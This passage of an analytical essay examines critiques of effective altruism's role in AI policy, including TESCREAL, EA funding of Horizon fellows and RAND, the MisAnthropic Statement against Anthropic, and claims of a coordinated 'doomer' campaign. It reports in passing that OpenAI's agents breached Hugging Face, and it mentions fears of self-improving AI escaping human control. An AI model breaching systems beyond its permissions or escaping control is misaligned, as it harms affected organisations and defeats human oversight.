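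Effects on attention are easier to test than effects on money, because researchers can change what people read and measure the response. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more. This is good evidence that public concern about catastrophe does not displace concern about immediate harms. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time in a session and may well pass one AI bill instead of another.

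The argument is stronger when it is about legislators' time, and Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) come close to making that case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They work with AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, and say they also take long-term risks seriously. They object to basing policy on abstractions such as superintelligence when the pressing need is to hold someone accountable for the systems in use.

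Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, jokingly imagines an America that left drones unregulated and paid "oddball drone bloggers" to worry about superintelligent dogs that sprout thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke works only for readers who already think a rogue AI is about as unlikely as a dog with thumbs. That view has been harder to hold since OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, though a breach is far less serious than extinction. Greenwood is more convincing about method, noting that aviation engineers studied mundane, likely accidents, such as drones hitting passenger jets, and had years of experience to draw on.

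Much of the dispute is over who gets to define "safety". In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this view, research on bias and privacy belongs to the field as much as research on rogue AI does, and a funder should judge each project on its merits. Some effective altruists would welcome that. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a forum post, calls Gebru's camp natural allies and urges support for her, while noting that she had tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

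Gebru's charge about the race is better supported than the distraction argument. One common way to train a chatbot is to have people rate its answers and reward the model for the ones they prefer. Researchers worried about safety, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped develop this method, and it made chatbots good enough to sell. Jacobin lists it among lines of safety research that have failed to solve alignment but have improved performance, and adds that many effective altruists make the same criticism. The movement's largest funder also backed OpenAI early on. The movement probably hastened the race, but Google and Microsoft had their own commercial reasons to build such systems, so it is hard to believe there would have been no race without it.

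Jacobin argues that AI safety can't be a neglected problem, since investors valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. This is a bad mistake, because they were paying for a company that builds and sells AI, and only some of its work goes into making AI safe. Jacobin also argues that AI safety is not tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for it. If that is right, it is a reason to stop building powerful AI and hardly a reason to worry less about it.

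### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

In 2023 Gebru and Émile Torres coined an acronym, TESCREAL, for seven ideologies that they regard as one family, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
- **Extropianism:** an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s.
- **Singularitarianism:** machines cleverer than humans will soon transform the world, and people should help to bring this about.
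- **Cosmism:** humans and their machine descendants should spread through space.
- **Rationalism:** the creed of an online community, gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better and began worrying about AI early.
- **Effective altruism.**
- **Longtermism.**

Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. The same people were linked to several of the movements it covers, and spelling out those links for each person had become "unmanageable". Nick Bostrom, for example, helped to found longtermism, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru said her main concern was eugenics.

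Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at almost everything, largely because thinkers in these seven traditions promised that it would bring utopia.
2. Those traditions descend from Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children.
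3. The eugenicists' prejudices, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, survive among those who want to build AGI.
4. So the pursuit of AGI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the companies escape blame.

Some of the history is sound. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises the paper's division of eugenics into two waves, the later of which includes transhumanism. There is also some evidence of surviving prejudice. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. Critics also cite the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country might matter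 substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries contribute more to innovation and economic growth.

Beckstead's remark is the most troubling of these for effective altruists because it follows from their own reasoning. If the far future outweighs everything else, people alive today matter mainly for what they contribute to it, and some contribute more. Unlike eugenicists, he did not claim that some people are inherently worth more, but the distinction may make little difference to a poor family that loses its bednets. Few effective altruists have acted on the idea, and the movement's global health money still goes overwhelmingly to poor countries.

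The argument about ancestry is much weaker. Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true or what its holders want now. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and it helps very little in predicting what people want done about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and has protested outside OpenAI's headquarters. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, yet his talk of spreading intelligence through the cosmos would fit the acronym as well as anything Yudkowsky has written. A category that includes both men cannot explain why they disagree about AI. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper, cautions that many people who work on AI have no idea they are close to these ideologies.

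Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. They argue that engineers can't test a system meant to do everything against a standard, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't do. They therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, such as reading X-rays, which engineers can test this way. AI companies do test each model before release, but many AI safety researchers would agree that these tests cover a small part of what people will use it for.

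### A moral excuse for billionaires

Left-wing magazines returned to effective altruism in autumn 2026, after the administration had put it in the news. Futrelle calls it a "techbro creed" whose excesses are far worse than gloom about AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The argument's premises are that very large fortunes give their owners power that nobody elected them to hold, and that effective altruism judges rich people by how much good their gifts do, with little attention to how they made the money or whether they should have it. If so, a billionaire can accept the philosophy, keep the power and feel virtuous.

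Torres points out that Effective Ventures bought an events venue for $18.5 million: Wytham Abbey, a manor house in Oxfordshire that Torres calls a castle. Torres also notes that wealthy backers provided up to $10 million to promote a book by William MacAskill, who told a television audience that he gave away half his income. The $10 million figure came from a whistleblower at a publicity firm and was a maximum, so the campaign may have cost much less. Torres compares the movement's leaders to televangelists, but has not always opposed the movement. When a colleague at a Cambridge research centre called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019, Torres strongly disagreed, but came to agree a few months later.

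Buying a manor house is embarrassing for people who tell others to count the cost of every bednet. At $5,000 a life, the purchase price would have saved 3,700 people. The buyers could answer that they still owned the building and could sell it, and that conferences bring in donors. That may be true, but the same kind of argument would justify nearly any comfort.

Gyauch-Lewis's claim about the motives of the rich is harder to believe. An oligarch who wants an excuse can find one that doesn't ask him to give his money away, as effective altruism does. Coefficient Giving has already given away billions. Most of Silicon Valley's billionaires never joined the movement, and several are among its loudest opponents. Only a handful of donors went "all in", chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

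The objection about power still holds, because giving away money doesn't mean giving up control of it. Scholars whom Taillandier and colleagues review had made this objection for years, arguing that the movement favours individual donations over political change and casts poor people as victims for rich people to rescue. One odd result is that Moskovitz, unlike most people, could put money into a technology he feared, profit enormously from it and then choose which of its critics to fund. He was an early investor in Anthropic and attended its board meetings without a vote, and his stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public. A New York Times report, quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, says that the moment "seems to fill him with worry", because he thinks AI is moving too fast for society to control. He says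 he invested to promote safety.

Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, expects the IPO to create many more such donors, because Anthropic has newly rich employees who belong to the movement or sympathise with it. But the objection applies to any private fortune spent on public questions, including those behind the super PAC that opposes AI regulation. It is an argument for taxing billionaires or limiting their political spending, and many effective altruists would vote for both. Taillandier and colleagues cite a survey that found most effective altruists were on the left or centre left.

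### What scholars found inside the community

Jacobin describes effective altruism as an "insular subculture" that spreads its money among its own members. Scholars who have studied the AI safety community partly agree.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It examines four places where this happens: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, AI safety research, and prize competitions. It concludes that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a prize for papers on AI risk attracts newcomers and adds to the literature that persuades later newcomers. In a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology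 Policy, Shazeda Ahmed added that members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching people who decide what to do about AI.

If the same group makes the forecasts, runs the research and awards the prizes, agreement within it is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, so outsiders have a fair reason to discount a survey of AI safety researchers. But most academic fields recruit and reward their own too. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than its rivals. The study appeared in the same special issue as the TESCREAL paper, whose tone Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* conveys by quoting a complaint about the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists".

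Taillandier and colleagues drew on 61 interviews to study AI safety and the movements around it. They see effective altruists as people who challenge established experts and try to remake whole fields, and they found members uneasy about this. "Everybody is self-taught," one said, pointing out that Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that the field avoided academia's baggage by developing outside universities, but perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths.

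The description may already be dated. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps who works with whom in AI safety research. It finds that people who work in both universities and companies link the two. The field now looks less like a club of amateurs and more like part of the industry it studies, which other critics hold against it.

### Too close to the companies

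Williams argues that the fight against AI development should not be left to effective altruists, because they have grown too close to AI companies and are too open to handing the future over to AI.

Effective altruism has close ties to Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Moskovitz held a stake in the company, and Carlsmith moved there from the movement's largest funder, as others had before him. The movement stands to lose friends, jobs and a great deal of money if governments halt the company's work, and this could affect its members' judgement even if none of them is corrupt.

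Williams's other reason concerns what critics call successionism, the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar case in *Suicidal Compassion*, which appeared in the same publication as Williams's essay. He argues that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. This reasoning extends the longtermist argument. If welfare counts the same whoever has it, and machines can have it, then enough happy machines outweigh all of humanity. Torres has long warned of something close to this.

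Very few effective altruists draw that conclusion, at least in public, and the movement's AI money mostly pays for work on keeping machines under human control. The movement also takes the welfare of AI seriously. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes it as a new cause, along with preventing a small group of people from using AI to seize power. A person can want to prevent machines from suffering without wanting them to replace humanity. Still, anyone who treats total welfare as the only thing that matters needs to answer Hendrycks's argument.

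### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a declaration against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long and makes these claims:

- Anthropic warns that AI systems which improve themselves could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first".
- It uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public.
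- It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
- It has "lobbied for self-serving regulation".
- It is "not a safe AI company", and people should oppose its "reckless attempt to amass power", which it justifies by appeal to the greater good.

About 430 people had signed by the next evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal winners, and the leaders of several groups that want AI development paused. Verdon and Torres both signed, and the website lists Torres as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". Hendrycks said, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

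The list shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one faction, but the signatories may not agree on what a safe AI company would be. Verdon presumably objects to one company holding so much power, while the campaigners for a pause object to the technology. Winning a Fields Medal also doesn't qualify someone to judge whether an AI company is safe.

Several of the claims have some factual basis. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet the company continues to build the systems that might cause them. Hours before the shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq that its "safety-first" culture set it apart. On the pledges, the Center for AI Safety says that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the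 company's rules for handling more dangerous models. The charge about lobbying concerns, among other things, a draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs has defended the bill as a translation of the company's published proposals.

Anthropic replies that it wants a "race to the top," in which a careful company's commercial success forces others to compete on safety. If rivals do copy its precautions, a company that both warns and builds may leave the world safer than one that only warns, but the signatories are right if rivals copy only its speed. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally is awkward for this argument, because a promise that holds only if competitors make it too gives them no example to follow.

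Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", though he didn't say how many. On the day of the sale, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that builds better AI.

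The list of signatories is also evidence against Williams. Geoffrey Irving, who signed, is chief scientist of Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. Nate Soares, who also signed, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the movement has funded for years. The organiser also once took money from FTX. These people publicly attacked a company whose success enriches the movement's largest donors, just before the biggest share sale in history. They may have risked little, since Moskovitz has voiced similar worries, but the movement's funding clearly has not stopped them from criticising Anthropic.

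### One target, incompatible reasons

The critics contradict one another about what effective altruism has done to AI. Gebru thinks it sped up a dangerous industry, while Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, thinks it is holding that industry back. Sankar's *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) says the movement is trying to restrict Americans' access to the century's most important technology. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) accused a network of advisers of shaping policy to favour Silicon Valley. By 2026 the administration and its allies were accusing much the same network of trying to cripple Silicon Valley.

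Both sides can be partly right about the past, because effective altruism helped launch AI companies and later paid for work on how to govern them. They disagree about what to do next. Gebru wants modest systems that engineers can test, Williams wants a halt, and the White House wants faster growth.

There is little sign that either side took its reasons from the other. The administration prompted the magazine essays, but Futrelle dismisses its story as a conspiracy theory and suspects that Trump was worried about the stock market, which had fallen after Dario Amodei wrote about the need to "pace" AI. Gyauch-Lewis mocks the administration's "unceasing hostility to both effectiveness and altruism". David Sacks, who led the attack from the right, had been making his own case for several years, based on regulation and "globalist institutions". Officials would gain nothing by quoting Gebru, who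 argues from present harms for more control of AI companies. Some writers in the tech world dislike both camps, though not equally. Pirate Wires' *Robots Are Racist* counts both Yudkowsky and Gebru among the "anti-AI" zealots, but it credits Yudkowsky with cogent writing about AI risk and attacks Gebru for believing that AGI is a white supremacist fantasy.

Both sides describe effective altruists as a few well-connected people with a great deal of money and plans for everyone else. Sankar compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims to know humanity's future and to have the right to impose it. Gyauch-Lewis sees an oligarchy, and Gebru saw "an overwhelmingly white male group" from Oxford and Silicon Valley.

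## The charge that a donor's network secretly steers AI policy

Since October 2023, reporters, members of Congress and a White House adviser have accused a network of effective altruists of secretly steering American AI policy. They place Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the movement's largest donors, at its centre. The funding is easy to document, though for a long time the public knew little about it. The accusers also claim that the recipients are carrying out a common plan, but most of the evidence they offer for this is further evidence of the funding.

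### Horizon's fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) relayed the main findings. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three chief allies in the inquiry, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

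The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped start. Horizon gives people with technical knowledge about ten weeks of part-time training, helps them find a host and pays for them to work there for a year or two. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that most fellows earned $105,000 a year. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people to work in government this way.

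Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, because Open Philanthropy has a public page on the fellowship's 2022 class that gives the cost, $2.87 million, and names all 15 fellows and their hosts. Five went into government, including one to Heinrich's office, and ten went to think tanks and similar organisations. Still, few people read a foundation's grants database, and a voter in New Mexico had no reason to check it to find out who was paying Heinrich's adviser.

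Politico also reported critics' fears that the fellows' network would draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would bind AI companies now. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets hosts and fellows decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. As Horizon's director, he has an interest in saying this, but there is some independent support for his answer. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and lists the conservative Heritage Foundation among the think tanks that have recruited fellows. Some fellows have published essays attacking the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

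However, a donor can influence policy without giving orders. A donor who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may expect that people who know a lot about AI will tend to agree. If so, he only has to get them involved in policy discussions.

The Examiner found some suggestive evidence of influence on policy. A fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on "supporting export controls", which many effective altruists favour as a way to keep advanced chips from China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of such chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. But plenty of national security hawks wanted the same controls for military reasons, so Banks may well have introduced the bill without the fellow's influence.

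Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reports that four senators sent a letter in January 2024 asking for $10 million for a new AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. Three of them, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, had fellows in their offices. The fellows may have helped to write the letter, but their presence doesn't show that they did. The three senators were also helping Schumer to lead on AI, and a senator with that job is more likely to want both an AI adviser and money for an AI institute.

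Other outlets adapted the Politico story to suit their readers, each blaming a different group. The Daily Caller News Foundation blamed a "left-wing billionaire-backed" philanthropy, while The New American, also on the right, accused companies of stoking fear to win profitable policies. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused the movement's think tanks of using their White House access to push a "hawkish anti-China agenda".

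None of this seems to have hurt Horizon much. Rutgers was still advertising the fellowship in 2026, for people able to start work by August 2027.

### RAND and the executive order

Politico's second big report, in December 2023, concerned RAND, a think tank that has advised the government for decades. In October President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, made companies tell the government how they protect the weights of their most powerful models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to copy a model. According to VentureBeat, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on the order's requirements, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and one of its senior scientists, Jeff Alstott, were "well-known effective altruists"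 who had worked together in Biden's White House.

The evidence of influence is much stronger for RAND than for Horizon. The Examiner reports that Matheny said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. Open Philanthropy's own records confirm that it gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million on the same terms in October 2023.

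A donor worried about AI gave $16 million to a think tank whose leader, Matheny, shared that worry, and the think tank helped shape the rules on AI. Matheny and Alstott had held their views, and worked in the White House, before the think tank received the money, though Politico's readers could easily conclude that the money had bought the rules.

Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, told VentureBeat that neither he nor his centre had taken part in or known about the order. He said the companies had promised the White House to protect their model weights months before RAND published its report on the subject. That is a good answer for his centre, but it doesn't cover Matheny or Alstott. He also complained of Politico's "conspiratorial tone", since advising policymakers is RAND's job. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, made the same point in DailyAI's *AI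 think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

Matheny's tie to Anthropic was a more serious problem but got less attention. While RAND was advising on rules for AI companies, he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. VentureBeat notes that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and that his term was due to end that December. But someone who helps choose a company's board should not also help write the rules it must follow, or should at least disclose the connection prominently whenever he does.

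VentureBeat's reporter had interviewed Nevo for an article on the theft of model weights without noticing that he and his four co-authors had strong ties to the movement. She later learned of the ties from Politico and the movement's forum. Ordinary readers had little chance of spotting ties that a specialist on the AI beat had missed.

### Questions from Congress

In the same week as the RAND report, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about the new AI Safety Institute. They urged NIST to be diligent in choosing who would get the institute's research money, and RAND was among their concerns. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), a press release from Valerie Foushee's office, lists the signers. According to AIPressRoom, they also warned of "significant disagreement" among experts over how to define or measure AI safety.

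That complaint does not depend on anyone having a hidden plan. A public agency should fund research that outsiders can check, whoever else pays the researchers. NIST promised to reply, and on 19 December it asked the public for advice on how to test AI models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted this. The signers had not turned against the institute. In February 2024, Haley Stevens's office announced that she and two other signers, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, had joined a request to give it another $10 million.

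The language soon became harsher. In April 2024 NIST appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had once advised Open Philanthropy. The Federalist (2024) called this part of a "broader infiltration" of government by effective altruists, but Christiano had been writing about AI risk under his own name for years, so his views were not secret. The Federalist also alleged "pay for play", because Moskovitz had met Biden after spending over $50 million to elect him. Large donors to both parties get such meetings, which is a good reason to limit political donations but has little to do with AI in particular.

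That September Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny. He argued that Biden's order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies, and mocked NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked RAND to explain its part in drafting the order, identify everyone on its staff who had worked with or for the federal government, and list every federal grant for work on misinformation or AI that it had received since Biden took office (Benton Institute, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, 2024).

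Asking what RAND had contributed to the order was proper oversight, and Congress might have asked sooner. The demand for names and for details of grants on misinformation, made two months before a presidential election, had more to do with Cruz's campaign against what he called censorship. In another letter that year, Cruz extended the suspicion to a British AI governance centre.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the rules RAND had helped to shape did not last long. The gifts continued, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million that May, partly for training in technology policy and a new centre on China.

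### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, extended the charge from influencing government to influencing public opinion. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires in the movement has spent $1 billion persuading them to. The figure comes from research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who maps hundreds of groups and concludes that they are a "top down" movement with no grassroots. As proof that "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms.

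The polls don't justify that conclusion. China differs from the United States in its press, its politics and its recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. To support the theory, Sacks would need to show that Americans became more negative about AI as the donors' money arrived, or that people in similar countries without such funding are more positive. The student and blogger Matthew Adelstein pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these donors pay to spread.

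Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also believes in the technology's benefits. By April 2026, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures close to Trump were attacking "doomers". Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, declined to comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which was a poor choice for a funder accused of secrecy.

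Critics could also apply the label to groups on the right. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on the origins of Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump supporters. If people from the movement start such a campaign without telling its audience, the audience can fairly complain that they weren't told who was addressing them. But that wouldn't mean Trump supporters who agree with the campaign were tricked into agreeing, since fear of AI is common among Americans who have never heard of Moskovitz.

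According to Scribner, Sacks repeated his phrase in September 2026, when the administration attacked effective altruism by name, and argued that groups linked to the movement were pushing rules that would handicap the United States. On 15 September Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which calls Moskovitz a Democratic megadonor and says he is accused of fuelling "what critics call a coordinated AI doomerism campaign". Coefficient Giving had itself announced the article's most striking figure, a plan to spend $1 billion on AI.

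### How the argument works

The later versions of the charge have much the same structure:

1. The writer traces money from one donor to several organisations.
2. The writer lists people who have worked at more than one of them or gone to the same conferences.
3. The writer notes that the organisations acted at about the same time.
4. The writer concludes that somebody coordinated them.

Bass (2026), for example, makes this charge in a post on X. He calculates that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He says the foundation funds most of the groups around METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and others that promote alarm, such as the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists. He writes that people "just shuffle between organizations" and concludes that METR "is on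 Anthropic's payroll" and that the whole network is locked into an "AI Doom Machine".

If Bass's figures are right, METR should disclose the connection whenever it reports on Anthropic. But a foundation's grants don't become payments from a company because the foundation owns shares in it, and a grant is not evidence that the recipient changed a test result. Bass also counts Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as a product of the network. But Coxon later joined the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban that would wipe out much of the value of the shares that supposedly motivate the scheme.

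Shared ties are weak evidence of coordination in a field this small. Nevo told VentureBeat that until recently effective altruists were one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone who has been in the field for long has probably met them. Suppose that four in five AI safety groups have some tie to Moskovitz's money. If two of those groups organise a letter on their own, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both have a tie. If Moskovitz directed them, both certainly do. Finding both ties therefore multiplies the odds that he directed them by only about 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.64), which would raise a 5% probability to about 8%.

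Better evidence would be something unlikely to exist unless people had planned together, such as a draft of a public letter in a funder's inbox before the event it responds to, a grant that required the recipient to campaign for a slowdown, or testimony from a participant. Lawsuits and leaks have produced documents and testimony of this quality about FTX and OpenAI's board. Matheny's remark to his colleagues is good evidence of RAND's influence on the executive order for the same reason.

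### The Stanford Review's investigation

The most detailed attempt to show a plan is Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), published on 29 October 2026 in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. Wang alleges "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. His account begins with the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he says involved over 1,200 agents. It then covers *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. The account then moves to Coxon's resignation.

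| Link | What supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 21 July | The companies' own statement | Documented fact |
| Two days later Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte an amended FRONTIER Act | Congressional records; Lieu cited the breach | Documented fact |
| Anthropic's money helps to explain the two bills | Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's | Weak association |
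| Guidelight and Encode supported the letter of 28 July | The organisers' own acknowledgement | Documented fact |
| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, has ties to effective altruism | An account on the movement's forum since 2015, a conference talk in 2016 and a job at Longview Philanthropy | Documented fact |
| Hedley has a link to Sam Bankman-Fried's money | Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, about two years before Hedley became a director there | Weak association |
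| Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, belongs to the same network | A past employer, and a gift to a political committee funded largely by a group that Anthropic backs | Weak association |
| Encode takes money from the movement's donors | Encode's own list of supporters, which includes Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund | Documented fact |
| Effective altruists planned the campaign in advance | The ties above and the order of events | Unsupported inference |
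| Coxon's resignation belonged to the same campaign | It came six weeks after the letter | Unsupported inference |

The campaign money looks worse than it is. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so a company's total in such rankings combines gifts from its employees and from any political committee it sponsors. Both men had also been interested in AI safety for years. In February 2024, they signed the House request for an extra $10 million for the AI Safety Institute. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one, so he can't have come up with it in the two days after the disclosure.

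Adler is an unlikely conspirator. He worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which celebrates technological progress. Wang points to a donation Adler made in April to a committee that Anthropic indirectly supports, but Adler has also publicly passed on other researchers' fears about Anthropic. People who dislike each other often give to the same political committee because they want the same law.

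Wang's argument about preparation is stronger. It is hard to collect 1,300 signatures from rival companies within a week, so somebody probably had a mailing list, and perhaps a draft, before the breach became public. Campaigners had certainly been arguing for a slowdown before then. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July, twelve days before the disclosure, on an essay that called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. But supporters of the idea were sharing it with reporters, which suggests that they were not campaigning in secret.

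Guidelight and Encode did coordinate the letter, and the organisers said so. Such letters need organisers, as petitions and marches do. To show something more sinister, Wang would need evidence that the signatories didn't know who was helping them, or that the nonprofits took instructions from a donor. He would also have to explain why 1,300 people would publicly ask the government to slow down the work that pays their salaries if they didn't mean it.

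### Was Jacob Coxon's resignation staged?

Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a hostile essay on the community that first took up AI risk. In pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, the model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon announced his departure on social media, and more than a hundred million people reportedly saw the post within a day.

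The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by a movement to which Coxon already belonged. Goertzel gives several pieces of evidence:

- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two of the movement's funds.
- In 2022 he reportedly received a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures. Goertzel attributes the amount to the Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings but concedes that it is "online gossip at this point".
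- 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, advises people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.
- Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of dangerous AI.

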